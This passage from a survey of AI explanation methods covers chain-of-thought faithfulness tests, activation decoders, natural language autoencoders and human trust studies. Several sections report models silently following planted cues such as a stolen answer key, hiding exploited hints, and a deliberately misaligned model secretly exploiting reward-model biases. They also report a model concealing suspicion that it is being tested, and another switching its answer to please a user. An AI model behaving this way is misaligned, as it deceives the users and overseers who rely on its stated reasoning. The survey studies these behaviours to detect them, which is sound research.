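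In a follow-up with 75 models, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) found that the correlation varies with how often insertions change the answer, even when the explanations are equally good. Suppose explanations mention 80% of the words that change the answer and 20% of those that don't. If half of all insertions change the answer, the correlation is 0.60. If only a tenth do, it falls to 0.41. The researchers therefore ask each model for both short and detailed explanations, and calculate how well mentions separate influential words from the rest at different levels of detail. Larger models did better on this measure and on the older ones.

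All these versions check only whether a word appears, so an explanation that mentions "joyous" in an irrelevant remark would pass, and one that uses a synonym might fail. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) instead changes a concept in the question, such as a person's gender, measures the effect on the answer, and compares that effect with how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered.

### Hidden cues in the prompt

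Random words rarely change a large model's answer, so another kind of test adds a cue that often does. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts containing cues, such as an expert's supposed opinion, that favoured a particular answer. The models often followed these cues without mentioning them in their chains of thought.

Interest in this test has grown with reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 of these models on 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a cue and then with each of six cues pointing to a wrong answer. The cues included claims that a Stanford professor believed the answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from a stolen answer key. When a model switched to the suggested answer, another language model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged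 relying on the cue.

Models acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases in which it changed their answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor in 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5%.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported much lower rates with similar cues, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with Young's 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's cues were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judges used different criteria. The judge alone can make a large difference. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares three ways of classifying Young's cases. A keyword search gives a rate of 74.4%, keywords combined with three judge models give 82.6%, and a single, stricter judge gives the 69.7% above.

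Young also searched the chains of thought and the final responses separately for keywords. On average, 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the cue, but only 28.6% of the final responses did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised, but a final response may be too short to mention the cue. Either way, a user who sees only the final response learns much less about what influenced it.

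Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits a cue is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the cue test were rated faithful by other tests. A cue could also change the answer through the chain of thought without being mentioned in it, as in the example of the hint and option B. This is a fair point about causal faithfulness, but the omission still matters, because someone who wants to know whether the model deferred to a professor needs the explanation to mention the professor.

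The test also works only on models that the cue misleads. It misleads stronger models less often, and the remaining cases may not be typical.

### Altering the written reasoning

To test whether the answer depends on the chain of thought, researchers can change the chain of thought itself. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, wrote flawed reasoning for 7,186 problems in seven areas, using OpenAI's o3 to generate it and GPT-5 to filter it. They insert the flawed text at the start of a model's own reasoning and let the model continue. The model counts as faithful on a problem if it meets three conditions:

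1. Without the inserted text, its reasoning and answer support the same conclusion.
2. With the inserted text, the rest of the reasoning and the answer follow from what came before, or openly identify what they reject.
3. The inserted text changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its answer.

Suppose a model correctly calculates that 12 × 15 = 180, but the inserted text gives the result as 170. If the model continues from 170 and answers 170, it is faithful, though wrong. If it continues from 170 but answers 180 without comment, it fails the second condition because its answer contradicts its stated reasoning.

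Han and colleagues tested 12 models and left out problems on which the inserted text matched the model's original conclusion. The models were faithful on 50.3% of the rest, with scores from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. The average was 24% for writing code and 28% for mathematics, but 70% for legal questions. In code and mathematics, a model has to correct an error to get the right result, and it often does so without stating the correction. Most failures violated the second condition.

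The third condition seems too strict. A model that points out the mistake in 12 × 15 and returns to its original reasoning and answer has behaved well, but it fails the condition because neither changed. The test also uses reasoning that the model did not write. The two GPT-OSS models often stopped following the inserted text immediately. This may show that they resist text they did not write, but it is weak evidence of whether their own reasoning is faithful.

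Comparing training methods is more informative because it applies the same test to versions of the same model. Training on written examples hardly changed MiMo-7B's score and lowered Olmo-3-7B's by about four points. Adding reinforcement learning lowered the score from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. It rewarded mainly correct answers and the right format, and rewarding correct answers does not encourage a model to report how it found them. Young describes a related result by Chen and colleagues, in which models that learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

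### Predicting answers from explanations

A simulation test checks whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers. Researchers usually have another language model make the predictions, because it can make thousands of them cheaply. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as predictors.

In the simplest version, the predictor guesses the model's answer to an input with or without seeing the explanation. The gain is the difference in accuracy. But an explanation can raise accuracy just by revealing the answer, which researchers call label leakage. The sentence frames in e-SNLI often do this.

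Hase and colleagues proposed a correction in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020). They first show the predictor only the explanation. If it guesses the model's answer correctly, the explanation leaks. They then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two results. Here is an invented example with 100 texts:

| Explanations | Texts | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
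|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 (60%) | 80 (100%) | +40 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 60 (60%) | 90 (90%) | +30 points |

The uncorrected gain is 30 points, and the corrected gain is (40 − 10) / 2 = 15 points. The correction keeps the leaking explanations because a good explanation often implies the answer. The corrected gain is positive even though the explanations that didn't leak the answer made the predictions worse. It also depends heavily on only 20 texts, which get the same weight as the other 80.

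Another solution is to tell the predictor the original answer and have it predict the model's answer to a related input. Repeating the original answer in the explanation then adds nothing. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took this approach with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The inputs were mostly rows from tables of data, such as patient records, written out as text. Each related input was another real row that differed in at most two features. Five smaller language models made the predictions, and the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

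normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they fix 6 of every 20 errors, for a normalised gain of 30%.

Every model's explanations raised accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, with a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always answer the same question the same way. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor would have reached only 78%, compared with 36% using the model's explanations.

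The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell in every model family, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But an outside model's explanation still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the gain came from reasons that any capable model might have given. Such reasons can help prediction if models tend to decide in similar ways, even if the explained model has no special access to its own computation.

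In 5% to 15% of cases in the same experiment, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. One question was about a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers of deaths are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again. The average normalised gain was 6% for such moral dilemmas, compared with 43% for diabetes cases.

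Both findings can be true because the gain is an average. Explanations that usually help may still be wrong in a particular case, and GPT-5.2's wording gave readers no reason to doubt the explanation. A successful prediction also doesn't prove that the stated reason caused the answer. If older patients in the data tend to have high blood pressure, an explanation that cites age can help someone predict the answers of a model that uses only blood pressure.

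### Training models to give faithful explanations

Any of these tests can also supply a training signal, as *Position* (2026) argues. Several earlier methods, which *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) summarises, train models so that the steps of a chain of thought have more influence on the answer. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that helps another model predict what the trained model would do in a different case:

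1. Add a cue to a question, for instance the user's own opinion. The counterfactual input is the same question without the cue.
2. Run the model on both versions.
3. Show a second model, the simulator, the version with the cue and the model's reasoning and answer. The simulator predicts the answer to the version without the cue. If it is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
4. If it is wrong, have the trained model rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's influence openly, with up to ten attempts until the simulator predicts correctly.
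5. Train the model to make the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely, then repeat the process.

For a faithful chain of thought c⁺ and an unfaithful one c⁻, each together with its answer, the loss is

loss = −R × log p(c⁺) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(c⁻) + ε)

The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite. The reward penalises the model only for reasoning that hides the cue or wrongly attributes the answer to it, not for following the cue.

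Hase and Potts trained GPT-OSS-120B and three Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 235 billion weights. They scored each simulator by the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers it detected and the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly cleared. A simulator that never reports an influence scores 0. For GPT-OSS-120B, the score rose by at least 31 points on all four data sets. On sentence pairs, the simulator detected 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%, so it had not simply learned to report every cue as an influence.

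In one example, a user asks whether eating a husband's last donut was a big deal, and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed without mentioning the user's opinion. After training, it first argued that the behaviour was inconsiderate and said it would answer "yes", then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered "no".

Training worked much better than instructions. On general-knowledge questions, it beat the best prompt by 25 points for the largest Qwen3 model. Rewriting reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten. On cues the model had not seen in training, it scored 81% with rewriting and about 67% with reinforcement learning. The largest and smallest Qwen3 models both started at 35% on unseen cues, but the largest improved to 70% and the smallest to 61%.

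The method has done much less for ordinary explanations. When the counterfactual was a related question instead of the same question without a cue, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four data sets, this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from its reasoning. Training on one kind of counterfactual did not help with the other. The score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a note marking it as incorrect. So the model seems to have learned to report one kind of influence rather than to describe its decisions in general. The model's accuracy usually fell by one or two points, far less than robust image classifiers lost in gaining readable explanations.

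### Do the tests agree?

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 4 to 8 billion weights to do well on one faithfulness test at a time, then measured their performance on the others. Four of the tests alter the chain of thought by cutting it short, adding a mistake, replacing it with meaningless symbols, or rephrasing it. A fifth test, unlearning, changes the model's weights to remove the knowledge used in one step, then checks whether the answer changes.

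Training on one of the four alterations improved the score on another in 96 of 144 combinations. If the tests had nothing in common, about half would have improved by chance, so they overlap only modestly. Training on added mistakes worsened the results for rephrasing in 8 of 12 cases, possibly because a faithful model should change its answer after a mistake but keep it after a rephrasing, and a model that learns to react to any change will fail the rephrasing test. Training on unlearning carried over more reliably, improving 47 of 55 results on the other tests.

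Two studies can disagree even about the same model. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest score of 12 models in Young's cue test, at 85%, but the second-lowest of 12 in RFEval, at 27.5%. A model can readily mention a professor's opinion and still not build on reasoning that someone else inserted. The studies also disagree about whether larger models do better. Siegel and colleagues found that they did in insertion tests, and Kalyvas and colleagues found that they were better at writing counterfactuals for their own answers. Young found almost no relation with size, and Mayne and colleagues found a clear one only among smaller models.

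Some measures may score unfaithful reasoning above faithful reasoning. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares human labels with a measure based on removing reasoning steps. Given one faithful and one unfaithful chain of thought, the measure scored the faithful one higher only 35% of the time, less often than chance. A model that has solved a problem can probably work out the answer again when a step is missing, so removing the step changes little. The human labels may also be wrong, since people can't observe the model's computation.

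*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) avoids human labels by editing the models. After changing a fact stored in a model, researchers have good grounds for knowing which of two explanations matches the fact it now uses, so they can count how often a faithfulness test prefers that explanation. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* reports that prominent tests often did no better than random scores in such comparisons. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two faithfulness measures to choose explanations as examples for prompts. The measures often disagreed about which explanations were faithful, and the choice between them affected how accurately the prompted models answered.

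## Describing internal activations in words

In the previous section, models wrote explanations of their own answers. Another approach is to record a network's activations and have a second program describe them. This doesn't rely on the network to report its reasons truthfully, but the second program can make mistakes or guess.

### Describing neurons in vision networks

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022) introduced MILAN, a program that writes descriptions of neurons in vision networks. For each neuron, MILAN collects the 15 images that activate it most and marks the regions where the activation is high. One neuron was active for grass only near animals, a pattern that no one-word label would capture.

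To get training data, the researchers showed people such regions and asked what they had in common. This yielded 60,000 descriptions of 20,000 neurons from seven networks. A captioning model trained on these descriptions estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would use the description d for the set of regions E. A language model estimates p(d), the probability of the same description for any neuron. MILAN takes 50 descriptions that the captioning model considers likely and chooses the one with the highest

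score = log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.1 for these regions and 0.05 for neurons in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.0001. The captioning model alone would choose "animals". MILAN chooses "grass near animals" because it scores −1.15, compared with −1.70 for "animals".

MILAN's descriptions were closer to human ones than those of earlier methods, which choose labels from a fixed set of concepts. But it made odd mistakes, such as describing a neuron that responded to brass instruments as "noodle dishes". *CoSy* (2024) points out that MILAN's reliance on one labelled dataset limits its use for other tasks.

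Hernandez and colleagues tested the descriptions more convincingly by acting on them. They trained a classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct class name printed in a corner. Its accuracy was 69.9% on ordinary photographs but 58.8% on photographs with random class names. MILAN's descriptions of 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined mentioned text, words or letters. Deleting 13 of these neurons raised accuracy on the misleading photographs by 4.9 percentage points, whereas choosing neurons without the descriptions gained less than one point. The gain falls to 3.1 points if the number of neurons to delete is chosen without using the misleading photographs. The descriptions evidently helped identify neurons that contributed to the errors, although deleting them recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

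### Describing neurons in language models

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labels with GPT-4 and applied the idea to text:

1. Show GPT-4 passages together with a GPT-2 neuron's activation for each token, and have it write a short description of what activates the neuron.
2. Have GPT-4 use the description to predict the neuron's activation for each token of a text.
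3. Score the description by how closely the predicted activations match the real ones.

The score is high if the predicted activations rise and fall on the same tokens as the real ones. This is a kind of simulation test for a neuron's activations instead of an answer.

OpenAI released descriptions and scores for every neuron in GPT-2. In a summary republished by AI Singapore (2024), the researchers acknowledge that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that GPT-4 did worse than people. Scores rose when the researchers used larger models to write the descriptions, or when GPT-4 suggested counterexamples and then revised its description after seeing their activations.

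Even a high score can mislead if most of the test passages strongly activate the neuron. The description "words for relatives" might fit all of those passages even if the neuron also responds to job titles and does not respond to "cousin". Thompson and colleagues, for instance, found that their neuron for examples was specific only at high activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) therefore treats a description as the claim that a neuron is active for all texts about a concept and for no others. It also tests whether intervening on the neuron affects the model as the description implies. Even the most confident of the GPT-4 descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal effect. This may be due as much to the neurons as to the descriptions, since a neuron that responds to several unrelated things has no short, accurate description.

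### Asking questions about activations

Later methods insert a model's activations into a second language model instead of showing it example passages. The second model then describes the activations or answers questions about them. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) compares this to training language models to answer questions about images, with activations in place of the image.

The training questions need known answers, so the researchers used conversations that include an instruction for how the assistant should behave, for example to talk like a pirate. They ran the target model on a conversation, saved its activations, and trained a copy of the model, called the decoder, to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Some of the activations come only from the user's message or the reply, so the decoder has to find traces of the instruction in them. Researchers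 can check a decoder by asking it for simple facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a broader mix of about a million examples. An activation oracle receives a question and the activations of one or more tokens. For each of those tokens, the program adds the list of activations v to the oracle's own activations h at a placeholder token, after scaling v to the same length as h:

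h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The training questions cover the assistant's instructions and yes-or-no facts about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive. In another task, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it received.

The researchers tested the oracles on models with secrets, including twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B that would each give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. It also beat such methods on two other kinds of secret, but on one of the three tasks, prompting the model without examining its internals worked better. The oracle often answers when it has little evidence, and its wording doesn't show whether an answer is a guess or is based on the model's activations.

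### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle's answer may also depend on how someone phrases the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid questions altogether. Their method resembles a sparse autoencoder, with English text in place of the latents. One copy of the target model, the verbalizer, receives a single token's activations h from one layer and writes a few short paragraphs. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only this text and produces an estimate ĥ of the activations. Training rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to a small error ‖h − ĥ‖², and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error. The measure of success is

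variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average of all the activations. A value of 0.7 means that the error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average.

These formulas don't require the text to make sense. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave a value of 0.3 to 0.4, and then penalised the verbalizer for departing from readable text. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the value only slightly, so the verbalizer was probably not hiding information in a private code.

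Many of the details are still false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, as were claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. These checks cover only claims about the input, because there is no text to check claims about what the model is thinking against.

The researchers tested some of those claims by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and about half of the completions ended in "mouse" or "house". The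 change may simply have made mouse-related words more likely. A second experiment is harder to explain that way. The model's instructions rewarded even numbers, and it usually gave one although the user had asked for an odd number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd numbers than a random change to the activations did. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

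### Could the description come from the input text?

Suppose a decoder receives activations from a text about the United States and, when asked for the currency, correctly outputs "dollar". It may have read "dollar" from the activations, or it may have recovered only "United States" and supplied the currency from what it learned in training. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information privileged if one can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model.

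Researchers first compared a LatentQA decoder with an ordinary copy of the same model that answered without the activations, seeing only the input text and the question. The questions covered six kinds of fact, including currencies and athletes' sports. With Llama 3.1 8B, both averaged 64% accuracy. With Ministral 8B, the ordinary copy averaged 68% and the decoder 61%. Earlier studies had evaluated decoders on these same questions, so good results in those studies do not show that the decoders learned anything from the activations beyond what was in the input.

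Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had an ordinary Llama model answer from the reconstruction. The Llama model's average accuracy was again 64%. A decoder could therefore do equally well by recovering the text and answering from it, although this does not prove that decoders do so.

To separate the target model's knowledge from the decoder's, the researchers trained the target model on biographies of fictional people and asked the decoder about them. In one version, the facts fitted the names, so someone with a name typical of a country was likely to come from there. In another, they shuffled the facts among the people. In the last, they made up the names and facts, including the foods and countries. The table gives the average accuracy over six attributes for Llama.

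| Facts the target model had learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Patchscopes is an older method that inserts activations into a copy of the model without further training. It produces one output per layer and counts as correct if any output contains the answer, so some of its 12% is probably luck. The decoder's drop from 33% to 4% suggests that it had mostly been guessing from the names. When the decoder received activations from the model with shuffled facts, its answers matched the unshuffled facts better than the facts that model had learned.

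The reverse experiment is even stronger evidence against the decoder's faithfulness. The researchers trained the decoder on facts about the made-up people, then gave it activations from a target model that had not been trained on them. A faithful decoder would have reported none of these facts, but this one reported the fact it had been trained on between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses account for some of this, but the decoder was still attributing its own knowledge to the target.

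The zeros in the last row are less conclusive. The decoder may have been unable to produce names it had never seen, or the activations it received may not have contained the facts. Karvonen and colleagues found that models trained on similar biographies answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes-or-no answer. Such knowledge may be hard for any method to read. The experiments also used only models with about 8 billion weights.

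### The developers' evidence

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled facts. Their oracles were right about 14% of the time for open models (about 5% without training) and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. This accuracy is low, but the facts were not in the input, and the oracles could not have learned them in training because they were trained only on the original models. The secret words were also absent from both the input and the oracles' training.

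As a control, *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the same user message to three versions of a model that each conceal a word. If the descriptions name the right word for each version, the information can't have come from the message. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of a secret-keeping version and recovered the word for most versions. So activations can yield privileged information, at least when training has given a model one simple secret. It is much less clear how often descriptions of ordinary models contain any. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists input reconstruction as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

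Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that their verbalizer cannot copy the input, because its descriptions are shorter than the texts it was trained on. But a short summary would be enough to answer many questions, and they acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their main evaluations.

Their audit of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 has a different weakness, which is that the autoencoder's descriptions might have come from its own training instead of the activations. The misaligned model was trained on fabricated research about biases in the program that scores a model's answers during training, and it learned to exploit those biases secretly. Automated investigators using an autoencoder could discover this without seeing the training data. But the autoencoder began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had already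 absorbed the same research. This is a concern given what Li and colleagues found when a decoder had information that its target lacked. Running the same autoencoder on the original model's activations would help to settle the question.

The autoencoders also seem to show that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes suspects it is being tested without saying so. Descriptions referred to a test in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never voiced this suspicion. The references generally became rarer, or at least no more common, when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that activations would change in the same way if they encoded only artificial wording or a benchmark's format. This objection seems right, because a verbalizer that detects the format of an exam question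 could write "evaluation" whether or not the model had concluded that it was being tested.

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before anything in the prompt obviously suggested it. This gave the researchers a lead they could check, and they found a real cause in training examples whose prompts had been translated into English while the replies were left in the original language.

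Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model has but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language, using either the text or an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's activations. With almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions, so they added something that it did not get from reading the text. But the far stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text did contain the information, though it was hard to extract.

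Bazzani and Mossing's results were weaker on whether a misleading mark beside one option had caused Qwen's wrong answer, a question closer to explanation. The descriptions became better at revealing this during the first 100 rounds of training, but neither 400 more rounds nor changes to the method helped further. They also cite a 2026 study in which several methods of reading activations, including autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different input.

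### Back to images

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) apply direct reading to models that combine a vision network with a language model. They give the model a blank white image, add the direction of one sparse autoencoder latent to the vision network's activations, and ask the language model what it sees. A blank image has no content to copy, so the objection about input text hardly applies. The language model could still invent a description, but descriptions produced with random directions scored much worse.

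To test a description, the researchers generated images from it with a diffusion model and measured how often such an image activated the latent more strongly than a random photograph did. For Gemma 3's vision network, this happened 68% of the time with the blank-image method. The rate was 79% when the language model instead saw the five photographs that activated the latent most, with activation heat maps, and 84% with both methods combined.

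The blank-image method has one clear advantage, which is that it helps avoid describing things that merely appear alongside what a latent represents. Photographs that activate a latent for branches often contain birds, and the method based on photographs described one such latent as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". The blank-image method described only branches and berries. Among the 300 latents on which the two methods differed most by another measure, the method using photographs with heat maps produced 125 descriptions of animals for latents that represented the background, while the blank-image method produced none. Hiding the inactive parts of the photographs reduced the number to 23, but it also lowered the score on generated images from 79% to 72%, so the language model evidently gets some useful information from the surroundings.

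## Testing whether people's trust is justified

The tests in the previous sections mostly use programs as judges, so they can't measure how an explanation affects the people who read it. Developers often promote explanations as a way to make people trust a model, but more trust helps only if it is justified.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) calls a person's trust in a model warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. A model is trustworthy if it can do what the person expects, such as answering correctly or treating all races equally. Suppose a user trusts an accurate model because it has an attractive interface. This does no harm as long as the model stays accurate, but the trust is unwarranted because the user would trust an inaccurate model with the same interface just as much. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate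 Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

Researchers can apply the definition by measuring how much people trust a model, changing how reliable the model is (for instance by degrading it or replacing it with one that is always right), and measuring trust again. The more trust changes along with reliability, the more of it is warranted. To tell whether explanations are responsible for the change in trust, researchers also need some participants to go through the same change without explanations, since people may notice a model's errors directly.

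Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trust requires risk. If people can easily answer a question themselves, or lose nothing when the model is wrong, asking whether they trust the model measures very little. By this standard, the sentence pairs in e-SNLI, which average 16 tokens, are unsuitable for studying trust. Reports of medical trials, which average 4,761 tokens in one data set, are better suited because they take effort to read and a mistake could matter.

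### Trust, reliance and understanding

Studies of trust can measure how much people say they trust a model, usually with a questionnaire. They can also measure reliance, such as whether people accept the model's answer or change their own, and understanding, which is usually measured by how well people can predict the model's answers. These need not rise together. For example, someone who learns that a classifier recognises wolves by the snow in the photo understands it better but should rely on it less.

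Reliance can also rise for the wrong reason, as in this invented example:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 70% |
| Gap | 30 points | 15 points |

The explanations made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. People accepted more of both, but acceptance of wrong answers rose twice as much. A researcher who measured only acceptance would report that the explanations increased trust. The gap between the two acceptance rates has to shrink as both approach 100%, but that does not fully explain the result, because the odds changed too. Without explanations, the odds of accepting a right answer were 3.5 times the odds of accepting a wrong one, and with explanations they were only 2.4 times.

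Whether explanations leave people worse off overall depends on how accurate the model is. If it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, people without explanations reject 24 right answers and accept 8 wrong ones, making 32 mistakes. With explanations, they reject 12 right answers and accept 14 wrong ones, making 26 mistakes. If the model is right only half the time, explanations raise the total from 35 to 42.5. Even with the more accurate model, explanations do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than twice as harmful as rejecting a right one, because they prevent 12 wrongful rejections but cause 6 wrongful acceptances.

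Even the drop from 32 mistakes to 26 doesn't show that the explanations worked, because people who accepted every answer without reading anything would make only 20. Telling people that the model is right 80% of the time could therefore have helped more. An explanation of a single answer is supposed to help people judge that answer, so a test should report how often they accept right answers, how often they accept wrong ones, and the gap between the two rates.

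### Predicting a model's answers to new inputs

Language models usually do the predicting in simulation tests, but people can do it too. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran such a test with 1,150 people and three image classifiers. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, predicted its answers to seven new images, and then repeated both steps twice with more images. Some also saw heat maps while studying, but nobody saw any while predicting, because a heat map might reveal the answer. Another group saw placebo maps, which marked the most eye-catching parts of each image and had nothing to do with the classifier.

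One classifier came from a repeat of the husky experiment and had learned to go by the background. Another distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which is hard for people without training. The last often confused two species of fox. For the huskies and foxes, half of the images were ones the classifier got wrong, so knowing the animals did not help people predict its answers. The table shows how often people correctly predicted the classifier's answer in the final round. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image.

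| Images | No explanation | Placebo | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% | 78.0% |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| Foxes | 58.8% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 61.4% |

Over all three rounds, both methods helped significantly with the huskies, and SmoothGrad also helped with the leaves. None of the six methods tested helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map may mark the ears of both foxes, which look much alike, without showing what about them mattered. The maps' scores on a deletion test did not predict how useful they were to people, which is a serious problem because the field ranks methods largely by such tests.

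In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran comparable tests on text and on tables of personal data. They assigned each of 32 students who had taken courses in computer science or statistics to one kind of data and one type of explanation. Ten students later took a second test with the other kind of data. Those who worked with text studied 16 short film reviews with a sentiment classifier's answers and predicted its answers to new reviews. Then they studied the same 16 reviews with explanations and repeated the predictions. In another version of the test, they saw an explanation for a review and predicted the classifier's answer to an altered copy of it. Here too, the researchers balanced the reviews so that guessing the true label would not work.

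Without explanations, the students were right 62.7% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed after they saw explanations, across both versions of the test.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Word scores from LIME | +1.0 points | ±9.6 |
| Words that are enough to fix the answer (Anchor) | +1.7 points | ±9.4 |
| The most similar known review | +3.7 points | ±9.7 |
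| Edits, step by step, that change the answer | −1.9 points | ±13.3 |
| All four combined | +3.8 points | ±11.1 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from zero. The fourth row directly tests counterfactual edits, the text equivalent of adversarial explanations, and they did not help. But their true effect could be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 11, so the study does not show that they are useless. The editing program was also much simpler than MiCE or iFlip. It tried changes at random and kept the version with the fewest edits that changed the answer.

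The students also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict which ones helped them with altered reviews. They rated the combination of all four among the best, although it produced no clear improvement.

Colin and colleagues object to always testing the same people first without explanations and then with them, because part of any gain may come from practice. If so, the true effects on text may be even smaller than those in the table.

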